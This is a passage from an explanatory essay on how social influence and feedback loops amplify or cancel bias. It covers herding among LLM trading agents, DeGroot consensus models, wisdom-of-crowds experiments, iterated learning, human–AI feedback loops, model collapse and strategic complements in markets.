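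Changing the colours of the signals mattered more. The original signals were white for good news and blue for bad. With green for good and red for bad, the models followed both signals in 99% of decisions in the slow-price version. With green and red swapped, this fell to 51%, and in another 25% the models traded against both signals. Claude 3.5 accounted for these errors, getting every decision wrong, while Claude 3.7 was hardly affected. If every agent in a market had been Claude 3.5, they would all have traded in the wrong direction without copying each other.

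Other studies disagree about how readily models follow each other's choices. Like Hansen and Lee, *Steering the Herd* (2025) found that models resist cascades. Its agents overreacted to private signals that contradicted their existing beliefs, so they needed stronger public evidence to ignore those signals. But *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about groups of interacting models.

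*Fin-Bias* (2026) measured how closely models' investment judgements matched those of financial analysts. When the analysts' ratings were not stated, commercial models typically scored between the mid-80s and low 90s out of 100, and open models between about 70 and 84. When the ratings were included, many models scored above 90. Most of the agreement existed without the ratings, so only the increase is evidence that the models followed them.

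The type of task may explain much of the disagreement. Hansen and Lee's models had a signal of known accuracy and a price to compare it with, so they could easily calculate an answer without considering anyone else. A model asked to judge a real company's shares has no such simple calculation, so other people's opinions may influence it more. The studies also used different models, and those that Hansen and Lee tested are now several generations old.

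## Revising judgements after seeing those of others

The farmers in a cascade each chose once. Members of a committee or a social network can keep changing their minds as they see what others think. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of this. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own previous estimate and those of the people they pay attention to:

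new xᵢ = Σwᵢⱼxⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j's estimate. Each person's weights add up to 1 and never change. If everyone is connected, at least through other people, and gives some weight to their own view, the estimates converge on a consensus. This consensus is a weighted average of the original estimates, in which some people's estimates can count for much more than others'.

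Suppose ten people form a star network, in which one person in the centre exchanges estimates with nine others who don't hear from one another. Everyone gives half the weight to their own estimate and divides the rest equally among their neighbours' estimates. Each outer person therefore gives the central person's estimate a weight of 1/2, while the central person gives each of theirs a weight of 1/18.

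A person's influence on the consensus is the sum of the weights they receive (including from themselves), each multiplied by the influence of whoever gives it. If c is the centre's influence and s is an outer person's, then

s = s/2 + c/18

so c = 9s. All ten influences add up to 1, which makes c = 1/2 and s = 1/18.

The centre therefore has as much influence as the other nine people combined. If the centre's first estimate is 20 too high and everyone else is right, the group ends up 10 too high, whereas a plain average would be 2 too high. If the ten people sat in a ring and each listened equally to the two beside them, they would all have the same influence and the consensus would be the plain average.

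### When a large crowd finds the truth

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, showed that a growing network of such people converges on the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero. They assumed that everyone's first estimate is right on average and that the errors are independent.

A star fails this test because the person at the centre keeps an influence of 1/2 however many people join. The consensus of the ten-person star has as much random error as a plain average of 3.6 independent judges, and a star of any size has more random error than an average of four.

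When all links are mutual and people weight their neighbours equally, the only obstacle to learning is someone whose links remain a substantial share of the total as the network grows. In general networks, a small group can also prevent learning if everyone pays it some attention, even indirectly. How quickly people agree does not show whether they are right. If everyone copies one person, they agree immediately on that person's error, and if everyone weights everybody equally, they agree just as quickly on the average.

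The model also assumes that everyone starts with an estimate. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2019) extends it to cases where only a few people do. A person's influence then depends on how many others first hear about the matter through them. If only three neighbours in a ring start with estimates, everyone else first hears about the matter through the outer two, so the middle one has less influence.

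### What averaging can't do to a shared bias

DeGroot's weighted average leaves a bias that everyone shares unchanged, just as a plain average does, because the influences add up to 1. The network can give more weight to one person's error and less to another's, but amplifying the shared bias takes some step beyond averaging. The consensus also stays within the range of the first estimates.

Turning estimates into a yes-or-no choice is one such step. Suppose six people put the chance of rain at 60% and four put it at 45%, so six would take an umbrella. If they all then adopt the average, 54%, all ten would take one. If the true chance is 45%, the mean estimate is 9 percentage points too high both before and after, but the share making the wrong choice rises from 60% to 100%. In *The network science of collective intelligence*, Centola (2022) warns that networks that improve numerical estimates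 can make yes-or-no decisions worse, and suggests asking people for a number instead where possible.

Selective display can also increase a shared bias. Suppose ten people share an upward bias of 5, their individual errors have a standard deviation of 10, and a feed shows everyone only the highest estimate because it attracts the most attention. Everyone moves towards that estimate, which will typically be about 20 too high.

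People can also add their bias again each time they read what others think. Suppose everyone has accurate evidence but adds 2 to their estimate because they want the answer to be high. Their first estimates are 2 too high. If they then average their own evidence equally with the others' conclusions and add 2 again, their new estimates are 3 too high. Repeating this raises the error to 3.5 and eventually to 4. In DeGroot's model, by contrast, bias enters only through the first estimates.

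### Does seeing other estimates make a crowd less accurate?

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. The students sat in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between answers they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing, depending on the condition. The students earned money only for accuracy, so they had no financial reason to conform.

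Students who saw others' estimates gave much more similar answers and became more confident, but the group's combined estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range of answers, and sometimes outside it.

This sounds worse for the students than it was. For any set of estimates,

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

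Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 70 and 110. Their mean guess is 90, which has a squared error of 100. The individual guesses have an average squared error of 500 and a variance of 400. If the two people see each other's guesses and move to 85 and 95, the mean is still 90. The truth no longer lies between the two guesses, but their average squared error has fallen to 125.

If the variance falls and the mean gets no worse, individual estimates must have improved. Farrell's reanalysis of the Zurich data, also from 2011, confirmed that they had. The original claim that influence undermines the crowd is a fair warning to outsiders who treat agreement as evidence, but the members' own estimates improved after they saw those of others.

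*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports a larger experiment, which Becker published with Brackbill and Centola in 2017. The 1,360 participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar. Some worked in networks of 40 where everyone had the same number of neighbours, and others in networks of 40 where one randomly chosen person had far more neighbours than anyone else. After making a first estimate, they twice saw the average of their neighbours' estimates and could revise their own. A control group revised without seeing anyone else's estimates.

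In the 13 decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the group's mean fell by 10%, from 0.69 to 0.62 standard deviations. In the control group, individual errors fell by only 3%, and the error of the mean didn't fall significantly.

DeGroot's model would leave the mean unchanged if everyone had the same influence. The mean improved because people whose first estimates were more accurate tended to revise them less. Suppose one person is exactly right and gives a second person's estimate a weight of 20%, while the second is 30 too high and gives the first's estimate a weight of 40%. The first person then has twice as much influence, and they converge on an estimate that is 10 too high, although their first estimates averaged 15 too high. The groups that improved most were those in which accuracy and resistance to revision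 were most strongly correlated. As with self-selection in betting markets, people who hold firm help the group only if they tend to be right. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes to exploit this pattern by taking each person's resistance to influence into account when combining a crowd's estimates.

In the centralised networks, the result depended on the first estimate of the person in the middle. When that estimate pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the group's mean fell by 43%, and when it pulled the other way, the error rose by 19%. The central person could help even when they were less accurate than the group. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, someone who says 120 still pulls the mean towards the truth. Over all the trials, the gains and losses roughly offset each other.

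A dominant person is less of a danger when people can see who has been accurate and choose whom to follow. In experiments that Centola reviews, groups with this information did better as their networks became more centralised around accurate members.

### Why the experiments disagree

Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the group's estimate. Centola likewise reports that detecting one reliably takes networks of more than 30 people. The error of the Zurich groups did fall slightly, but Lorenz and colleagues give a different reason. On the murder question, for example, most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high. The true figure was 198, but the mean first guess was 838, so seeing a group average could pull a typical low guess up towards the truth. On questions where the typical guess is already too high, the same upward pull would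 increase the error.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reach a similar conclusion from four earlier datasets with 2,885 participants. They find that the effect of social influence depends on both how centralised the network is and how the first estimates are distributed, in combination, so a decentralised network does not guarantee improvement.

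The results of the two main experiments are more similar than their titles suggest. In both, social influence made estimates more alike and individuals more accurate. The results differ on the group's mean, which changes much less. The direction of that change depends on who defers to whom and how the first guesses are distributed. A group of 12 may easily show no clear change in its mean.

Groups whose members share a political bias are a harder test. In an experiment published in 2019 by Becker, Porter and Centola, groups of only Republicans or only Democrats answered factual questions with political overtones, such as how much unemployment had changed under President Obama. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, individual answers became 35% more accurate after people saw those of others in their own party. Each party's answers also moved closer to the other's,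 although the parties had no contact.

Averaging alone could produce some of this. Once the most extreme answers in each party disappear, a typical Republican and a typical Democrat are closer together even if neither party's mean has moved. But Centola's review reports that both parties also became more accurate as groups, which averaging with equal influence would not achieve on its own. The review also cites studies in which decentralised networks helped smokers judge the risks of smoking more accurately and reduced race and gender bias in doctors' treatment recommendations.

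As Becker points out, the participants in the partisan experiment were motivated to be accurate. People who want to win an argument may respond differently. Even wanting to be accurate may not prevent polarisation when people must also work out whom to trust. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated agents whose only goal was to find the truth. The agents still polarised, partly because of the network and partly because of a common strategy they used for judging how reliable their sources were. Each made the other's effect worse, and the problem grew with the size of the network. DeGroot's model leaves out such judgements of reliability, since its weights never change.

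### How a visible count makes a hit

In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied choices rather than estimates in an online music market. Some visitors decided which songs to download without knowing what others had chosen. Others could see how many times people had downloaded each song. The researchers divided the second group among several separate copies of the market, so that each copy would develop its own download counts.

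Showing the counts made success more unequal, because the hits became bigger. It also made success less predictable, because a song could be a hit in one copy of the market and do much worse in another. According to Lorenz and colleagues, the result shows that almost any song of average quality could become a hit.

A simple model (not the researchers' own) shows why inequality and unpredictability go together. Suppose two songs are equally good and each has one download. If 100 visitors each choose which song to download by tossing a coin, the chance that either song gets more than 60 of the new downloads is about 4%. If each visitor instead picks a song with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far, every split from 0–100 to 100–0 is equally likely, and that chance rises to 79%. The visitors don't prefer either song, so a lopsided result is a bias that the market created, and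 another run could easily favour the other song.

*A normative theory of luck* concludes that under strong social influence, the more popular of two things can be the worse one. But as Lorenz and colleagues note, musical taste has no correct answer, so an experiment like this can't show whether influence makes people less accurate.

### A small bias that compounds

Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *Bias amplification in experimental social networks is reduced by resampling*, used a task with a correct answer. Participants saw 100 blue and green dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. The split was always 51 to 49 or 52 to 48. Everyone earned a bonus for a correct answer, and some also earned money for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered. People tend to see what they hope to see, so this extra payment could bias their judgements even though it gave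 them no reason to report that colour more often.

The first experiment had 2,400 participants in 40 separate populations, each recruited in successive waves. In 20 populations, people judged alone. In the other 20, everyone after the first wave saw how many of the previous wave's eight participants had chosen each colour. Half of the populations of each kind had the bonus per dot, so only ten combined it with social information.

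Those ten populations mixed people paid for green with people paid for blue, but the software switched the colours where necessary so that everyone saw judgements with the same bias as their own. An unbiased participant would choose the paid colour half the time. People with the bonus chose it on 56.2% of trials when alone and on 61.8% in the networks, so the bias nearly doubled, from 6.2 to 11.8 percentage points. Part of the 6.2 points may be chance, because people who judged alone without the bonus chose a colour arbitrarily assigned to them without their knowledge 52.6% of the time.

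Hardy and colleagues model the probability that someone chooses green as

1/(1 + exp[−α(k − n/2) − γ − β])

where k is the number of people, out of the n shown, who chose green. The influence of each visible judgement is α, the evidence in the dots is γ, and the person's own bias towards green is β. Each wave passes on the bias it received and adds its own.

They estimated the bias of people judging alone at 0.26 and α at 0.23. If we ignore the dots and chance variation, these figures imply that 56% of the first wave choose the paid colour, then 59% of the second and 61% of the third, with the share levelling off just below 62%. This is close to what happened. But even after allowing for what people in the networks had seen, their estimated bias was higher, at 0.37, so compounding may not be the whole explanation.

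The formula is equivalent to the one Okawa applied to debates among language models. The feedback gain is at most αn/4, which here is 0.46. Because the gain is below 1, the bias stops growing at a little under twice its original size. The gain would pass 1 if people gave each visible judgement slightly more than twice as much weight. It would also pass 1 if they saw 20 judgements instead of eight and gave each the same weight, though they would probably give each one less.

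The evidence in the dots also compounds, because γ enters the formula in the same way as β. People in the networks were therefore both more biased and more accurate. With the bonus, accuracy was 60.8% for people judging alone and 64.6% for people in a network, and the gain came on trials where the right answer was the colour they were paid for. Hiding everyone's judgements would have removed both the amplification of bias and this gain in accuracy.

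### Showing people a fairer sample

Hardy and colleagues looked for a way to keep the information and remove the bias. They borrowed a statistical method called importance sampling, which uses a sample from one distribution to imitate a sample from another. After each wave, their procedure had four steps:

1. Estimate each participant's bias and how green each display looks, using only the participants' answers. Someone who says "green" more often than other people judging the same displays probably has a green bias.
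2. For each answer, calculate q, the probability that this participant would give it, and p, the probability that they would give it with no bias.
3. Give the answer a weight of p/q, so that an answer against the participant's bias counts for more.
4. Draw eight answers at random from the wave's eight, with chances proportional to their weights and allowing repeats. Show the resulting count to a participant in the next wave, and make a new draw for each of the others.

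Suppose a display gives no clue either way, and eight people each have a bias that makes them say "green" 60% of the time. Each "green" gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, and each "blue" gets 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. If six say "green" and two say "blue", the total weights are 5 and 2.5, so the next person will see an average of 5.3 greens out of eight instead of six. Over many such groups, the average share of greens shown falls from 60% to about 50%.

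If the dots do favour green, both p and q are higher for "green", so the method leaves most of the evidence in place. It can be applied without knowing the right answer.

A second experiment, with 2,464 new participants, tested the correction. This time each network contained only people paid for the same colour. The table shows the results from both experiments for participants with the bonus.

| Condition | Chose the paid colour | Chose correctly |
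|---|---|---|
| First experiment, alone | 56.2% | 60.8% |
| First experiment, network | 61.8% | 64.6% |
| Second experiment, alone | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Second experiment, network | 56.7% | 63.0% |
| Second experiment, network with corrected sample | 54.5% | 62.1% |

The correction removed most of the amplification and kept most of the gain in accuracy. The small difference in accuracy between the two kinds of network was not statistically significant.

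A real platform's algorithm could use the same weights to choose which of a user's contacts' posts to show them. Hardy and colleagues suggest estimating users' political leanings from the links they share, but they tested the method only on dots. The method also can't show a view that nobody in the network has expressed. If all eight people say "green", every possible draw is eight greens, so the correction has to start before the network becomes unanimous.

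The method also needs a definition of "unbiased". In the experiment, equal numbers of people had a green bias and a blue bias, so it was safe to assume the average bias was zero. Elsewhere, Hardy and colleagues propose using the average of the wider population as the target. This can correct a group that is more biased than the wider population, but it doesn't remove any bias the whole population shares.

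## Passing judgements from one learner to the next

The people who judged dots could see the dots as well as other people's answers, but a child learning to speak has only the sentences of people who learned the same way. In *iterated learning*, each learner infers a rule from the previous learner's output, then produces output for the next learner to learn from. AI systems now pass on text this way too, when one model rewrites another's work or trains on it.

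### A chain with two rules

Suppose a village has two ways of forming the past tense of a verb, A and B. Neither is better, so an unbiased population would use each half the time. Every child starts out favouring A 60:40, hears one example from one adult and adopts a rule. The child later provides the example for one child in the next generation. Adults sometimes slip, so an example matches the speaker's own rule 90% of the time.

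Bayes' rule gives the child's belief in A after hearing an A:

(0.6 × 0.9)/(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.931

After hearing a B, it is

(0.6 × 0.1)/(0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.143

Suppose children choose in proportion to their beliefs, so that a child who is 93.1% sure of A adopts it 93.1% of the time. The child of an A speaker then adopts A with probability

0.9 × 0.931 + 0.1 × 0.143 = 0.852

and the child of a B speaker does so with probability

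0.1 × 0.931 + 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.222

The share of A speakers, a, stops changing when a = 0.852a + 0.222(1 − a), which gives a = 0.60. If the first adult speaks B, the chance of speaking A is 22% for the first child, 36% for the second, 45% for the third and 59% for the tenth.

If examples match the speaker's rule only 55% of the time, the two beliefs become 0.647 and 0.551. The chance of adopting A is then 0.604 after an A speaker and 0.594 after a B speaker. The share again settles at 60%, almost immediately.

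Now suppose children always adopt the likelier rule. When examples are right 90% of the time, they copy whatever they hear. The share of A speakers, a, stops changing when a = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), so it settles at 50% and the bias disappears. When examples are right 55% of the time, even a child who hears a B is 55.1% sure of A, so every child adopts A, starting with the first.

| How learners choose | Examples right 55% of the time | Examples right 90% of the time |
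|---|---|---|
| In proportion to their beliefs | 60% A (bias reproduced) | 60% A (bias reproduced) |
| Always the likelier rule | 100% A (bias amplified) | 50% A (bias cancelled) |

For learners who adopt the likelier rule, the switch happens when examples are right 60% of the time, because one example then exactly offsets the initial 60:40 lean.

The model comes from *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007). The paper proves that learners who choose each rule in proportion to how strongly they believe it end up reproducing their initial bias, however much evidence each one sees. The only condition is that the chain can get from any rule to any other. The bias acts on every learner, while the first speaker's example enters the chain only once.

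Whether the 100% counts as amplification depends on the baseline. It is higher than the children's initial 60% belief in A. But a child who always adopts the more likely rule would choose A every time even without hearing anything, so compared with that baseline the chain has only preserved the bias.

The cancellation is also fragile, because it requires every example to distinguish the rules. Suppose half of the examples sound the same under A and B. A child who hears one of these follows the initial lean and adopts A. Even if the other examples are right 90% of the time, the share of A speakers settles at 92%. That share is the same whether the initial belief in A is 51% or 89%, because only the direction of the lean matters.

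### Slight preferences and near-universal habits

A slight preference can grow more in a language because a language has many rules. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, modelled languages with four meanings, each expressed by one of four classes of word. Four of the 256 possible languages are completely regular, which means they use the same class for all four meanings. Learners with no preference would give these four languages a combined probability of 1.6%, while the learners in the model gave them 2.3%. When each generation heard only three examples and adopted the likeliest language, 84% of the population ended up speaking a regular language. With ten examples, 58% did.

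Regular languages become dominant because they are easier to pass on. A learner can pick up a regular pattern from any one example, but can learn an irregular form only by hearing that form. Common irregular forms survive because everyone hears them, which would explain why the ten most frequent English verbs all have irregular past tenses.

Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths developed this argument further in 2007. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* points out that, if they are right, the strength of a bias in individuals may be unrelated to how widespread its effect is. A habit that nearly everyone shares would then be poor evidence of a strong individual bias.

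In an experiment published the same year, Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky tested the theory on 288 students. Each student saw 50 examples of paired bar lengths, then predicted the second length from the first for a new set of bars. These predictions became the next student's examples. The researchers ran 32 chains of nine students. The first student's examples in each chain followed a rising straight line, a falling one or a U-shaped curve, or were paired at random.

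Whatever the first student saw, 28 of the chains converged on a rising line, which earlier research had found to be the easiest relationship for people to learn. Three converged on a falling line and one never settled. The chains clearly moved towards the students' bias, but the result doesn't show whether they reproduced an overwhelming preference for rising lines or amplified a moderate one.

The theory assumes that all learners have the same bias. When they don't, those with the strongest biases have a disproportionate influence on the outcome. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reviews this result, from work by Navarro and colleagues, under the phrase "extremists win". Suppose half of the village's children lean 60:40 towards A and the other half lean 95:5 towards B, in random order. If they choose in proportion to their beliefs and examples are right 90% of the time, the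 share of children choosing A settles at 23%, although the average initial belief in A is 32.5%. This happens because children with a strong lean mostly pass on their own preference, while those with a weak lean mostly pass on what they heard.

Researchers also use iterated learning to measure the biases of language models, by feeding a model's answers back to it until they settle. This method reveals the model's initial beliefs only if the model picks each answer with a probability that matches how strongly it believes that answer. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) therefore proposes a way to tell whether a model picks its answers randomly in this way or deterministically.

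### People learning from a model that learned from people

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) put an AI system in the middle of a chain. Fifty people saw 12 faces at a time for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, so an unbiased person would say "more sad" 50% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on the 5,000 answers. A new group of 50 people then judged faces and could change each answer after seeing the network's. In a parallel chain, people took the network's place.

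| Stage | "More sad", chain with AI | "More sad", people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53% | 53% |
| Network or people trained on the first group's answers | 65% | 55% |
| New group, before seeing others' answers | 50% | 51% |
| New group, while seeing the answers from the second stage | 56% | 51% |

The last row covers people's first answers to each set of faces, given before they saw the network's response, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying. The bias grew with exposure, from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. The chain of people showed no significant increase.

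The network amplified the bias because its training data were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, its own bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same 3-point bias, it called every set of faces "more sad". Nothing in the faces predicts a random label, so the most accurate strategy is to always give the more common answer, which is right 53% of the time. The same thing happens in the village of unreliable speakers, where always picking the likelier rule turns a 60:40 lean into 100%. The network trained on the participants' real answers, which were right only 63% of the time, had a bias of 15 points.

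People were also more likely to change their answer when the AI disagreed with them (33% of cases) than when another person did (11%). The rate for the AI fell to 17% when the researchers described it as a person, and the rate for people rose to 32% when the researchers described them as an AI. The network's more biased answers and the AI label both contributed to the bias that people learned. With either one alone, the share of "more sad" answers reached about 55% by the last block.

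An accurate system has the opposite effect. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, and saw an algorithm's answer after giving their own. An algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. One whose answers were about 25 points too high raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points, and a longer experiment with a similar algorithm produced a bias of 5.0. Glickman and Sharot measured equally large effects from the accurate algorithm and the biased one, but people thought the biased one had influenced them less.

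The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. When prompted for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. People who saw these pictures became more likely to pick a white man from a line-up as the probable financial manager, while people who saw abstract patterns did not.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but in the experiment with the faces they didn't train a second network on the answers of people who had worked with the first. The experiment therefore can't show whether the bias would keep growing or level off. It also began with a bias that people largely lost with practice. The first group said "more sad" 57% of the time in their first block and 52% after that.

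Dohnány et al. argue that chatbots' tendencies and users' own biases can reinforce each other over long conversations, entrenching harmful beliefs in vulnerable people. They propose a framework but do not measure how often this happens.

### Models rewriting one another's text

In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message down a line and laugh at what comes out. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran the game with language models. Each model received a text, carried out an instruction such as "rephrase" or "continue", and passed the result to the next, for 50 steps. To see whether the chains moved towards a fixed point, the researchers fitted a straight line to each property of the text:

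value at the end = I + s × value at the start

If the slope s is 1, differences between the starting texts remain, and if it is 0, all chains end at the same value. The value that the line leaves unchanged, called the fixed point, is I/(1 − s). For example, if I is 2 and s is 0.5, a text that starts at 10 ends at 7, one that starts at 0 ends at 2, and one that starts at 4 stays at 4.

Toxicity, positivity and difficulty all drifted towards such values. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger with open-ended instructions such as "continue" than with more restrictive ones such as "rephrase". The final texts often differed significantly from those after a single step, so testing one output at a time would have missed part of the drift. Training a model further could change both the strength of the pull and the value the texts drifted towards.

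More recently, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, studied the wording itself by having four models rephrase 450 opening sentences from books, film scripts and news stories 50 times in succession. When the models always chose the most likely next word, the chains soon got stuck on one sentence or a short cycle. One model alternated indefinitely between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the models chose words at random in proportion to their probabilities, excluding the least likely words, they kept producing new sentences for much longer. Alternating between two different models also produced more variety, though some sentences still came back.

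*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found cycles that were harder to break. They persisted across models, prompts and text lengths, and changing the randomness or switching models disrupted them only slightly. The difference may come from what the researchers counted. Geng and colleagues looked for exact repetition, whereas this earlier paper looked for alternation between clusters of similar paraphrases. A chain can produce a new sentence every time while moving between the same two clusters. Similar cycles can occur when models revise computer code. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), models repeatedly revised programs and, with some prompts, alternated between a few versions.

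Translation gives clearer evidence of damage than repetition, which is not a bias in itself because two sentences can mean the same thing. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that information became more distorted as chains of translations grew longer, and that adding languages or models often made this worse. The amount of distortion depended on which languages the text passed through. Mixing models can therefore keep the wording varied even as the content becomes less accurate.

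*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) reviews experiments in which a loop's text converged, oscillated or kept wandering, depending on the prompt and on how each output fed into the next step.

### Training on model-generated text

In the telephone game, the models themselves stay the same. A slower loop occurs when developers train a model on text that earlier models wrote. The gradual deterioration that can follow is called *model collapse*.

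Some of the loss occurs even without bias, because each model learns from a finite sample. A phrase that occurs on average once in 10,000 sentences has a 37% chance of being absent from the next 10,000. If it is absent, a model trained only on those sentences cannot learn it. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) shows, for a simple model of word pairs, that many patterns would pass unchanged from one generation to the next if each generation's text were infinitely long.

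Bias pushes the loss in a particular direction. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two small language models for ten generations, each time on 50,000 passages from the previous generation. Every generation started from the same original model, so only the text carried changes forward, as in a chain of human learners. The share of regular English verb forms rose from 62% to 87%. Rare irregular forms such as "wrung" gave way to regular ones such as "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth, as the theory of iterated learning predicts. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept only 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

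Choosing which text to pass on slowed the process. When a larger model scored the passages on how well they conveyed information and the researchers kept the top 70%, the share of regular verb forms rose only to 71%. This filter also preserved the systematic match between sentence structure and meaning, whereas discarding 30% of the passages at random did nothing to preserve it. Like the resampling that Hardy and colleagues applied to judgements of dots, the filter changes what the next learner sees without changing the learner.

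Developers can also mix in human text. Suppose each round of training adds a lean of d to whatever lean is already in the data, and a share h of the data is new text from unbiased people. Then

new lean = (1 − h) × old lean + d

which settles at d/h. If d is 2 and there is no human text, the lean grows by 2 every generation without limit. With 10% human text it levels off at 20, with 50% at 4, and with 90% at 2.2. The feedback gain is 1 − h, so any fixed share of human text stops the endless growth, but a small share still permits a large bias. If the human text has a lean of its own, the final figure is higher by that amount.

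This may help reconcile two findings that Guo and colleagues cite. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that accumulating human and model-generated data together protects against collapse, while Dohmatob and colleagues found in 2025 that even a small fraction of model-generated data can cause it. Researchers have used at least eight definitions of collapse. In the formula, mixing the two kinds of data prevents collapse if collapse means deterioration without limit, but not if it means doing worse than a model trained on human text alone.

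## Incentives to match others or to do the opposite

A farmer who copies the neighbours, or a child who copies a parent, does so to learn from their choices. Agents can also have a reason to respond to people they learn nothing from. For example, a shop owner who knows that a rival's prices are too high may still earn more by raising prices too.

Suppose two bakeries have no costs, and each sells this many loaves a day, with prices in cents:

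120 − 2 × own price + rival's price

Suppose two bakeries compete, and each earns most by charging 30 cents plus a quarter of the other's price. If both get this right, they charge 40 cents. If one charges 50 cents by mistake, the other's best response is to charge 42.5 cents, which makes the average price 6.25 cents too high. The average would have been only 5 cents too high if the other bakery had stayed at 40 cents. Prices here are *strategic complements*, which means that when one agent does more of something, others have a reason to do more of it too.

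Now suppose two owners of mineral springs each decide how many bottles to fill, and the price of a bottle in cents is 120 minus the total number of bottles. Each earns the most by producing 60 bottles minus half of the rival's output, so both should produce 40. If one produces 50 by mistake, the other should cut back to 35. Average output is then 2.5 bottles too high, instead of the 5 it would be if the other stayed at 40. Quantities here are *strategic substitutes*, because when one agent does more, the others have a reason to do less.

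### What a biased minority does to the average

The same reasoning works for a large population. Let k be the slope of the agents' best response, meaning how far their best action moves when the average action moves by one unit. It is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. A share m of the agents hold to an action that is off by d. The rest have no bias and correctly anticipate the average, A, so their own actions are off by kA. The average is therefore

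A = md + (1 − m)kA

which gives

A = md/[1 − (1 − m)k]

The biased agents may respond to the average as well, and add their bias of d on top. Then A = kA + md, so

A = md/(1 − k)

The table uses a biased minority of 25%.

| Slope, k | Biased agents hold to their action | Biased agents respond too |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (complements) | 0.77d | 2.5d |
| 0 (no response) | 0.25d | 0.25d |
| −0.9 (substitutes) | 0.15d | 0.13d |

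The agents' individual biases average 0.25d, so complements amplify the bias and substitutes cancel part of it. With complements, most of the group's error comes from the unbiased agents. When k is 0.9 and the biased minority doesn't adjust to the others, each unbiased agent is off by 0.69d, even though it is making the best choice available. If the minority also adjusts, the group's average is off by 2.5d, which is more than any single member's bias.

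In the second formula, k is the feedback gain, and 1/(1 − k) is the same multiplier that applied to debates among language models when the models influenced one another weakly. Neither formula depends on the number of agents, so a larger market with the same mix of agents would be just as wrong.

Naive agents influence the outcome by more than their share of the population when agents have an incentive to match others (complements), and sophisticated agents do when the incentive is to do the opposite (substitutes). This principle comes from Haltiwanger and Waldman's *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985), and they applied it to whole economies in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989).

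Fehr and Tyran conclude that a small amount of irrationality can have a large effect under complements, while a minority of rational agents may be enough to produce a rational outcome under substitutes. The claim about substitutes requires the rational agents to respond strongly. If 75% of agents are biased and k is −0.9, the average is off by 0.61d. To reduce that to 0.1d, each rational agent would have to move 26 units in the opposite direction for every unit that the average is off. A trader with a lot of money might be able to do that, but a spring owner can't.

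### Money illusion, one's own and other people's

*Money illusion* means judging a sum by the number of dollars instead of by what they will buy. If a country's money supply falls by two thirds and everybody knows it, all prices should fall by two thirds at once and nobody should be richer or poorer. Fehr and Tyran (2001), in *Does Money Illusion Matter?*, tested this with a price-setting game in which prices were complements. Players in groups of four acted as firms. Partway through, the experimenters cut the money supply by two thirds, which lowered the equilibrium price from 18 to 6. (At an equilibrium, everyone's price is the best response to everyone else's.)

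Players read their payoffs from a table. Some tables gave real payoffs, while others gave nominal payoffs, which players had to divide by the other firms' average price to get the real payoff. For example, a real payoff of 40 would appear as 720 when the other firms charge an average of 18, and as 240 when they charge an average of 6. A player who assumes that a larger nominal payoff is always better will be reluctant to lower prices.

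A player who keeps prices high after the cut may have money illusion, or may have none but expect the others to have it. Both lead to the same choice because prices are complements. To separate the two explanations, Fehr and Tyran gave some players computer opponents that followed a known rule, so these players didn't have to guess how their opponents would think.

| | Real payoffs | Nominal payoffs |
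|---|---|---|
| **Computer opponents** | Neither kind of illusion can matter | Only the player's own illusion can matter |
| **Human opponents** | Doubts about how fast others will adjust | The player's own illusion, plus beliefs about other people's |

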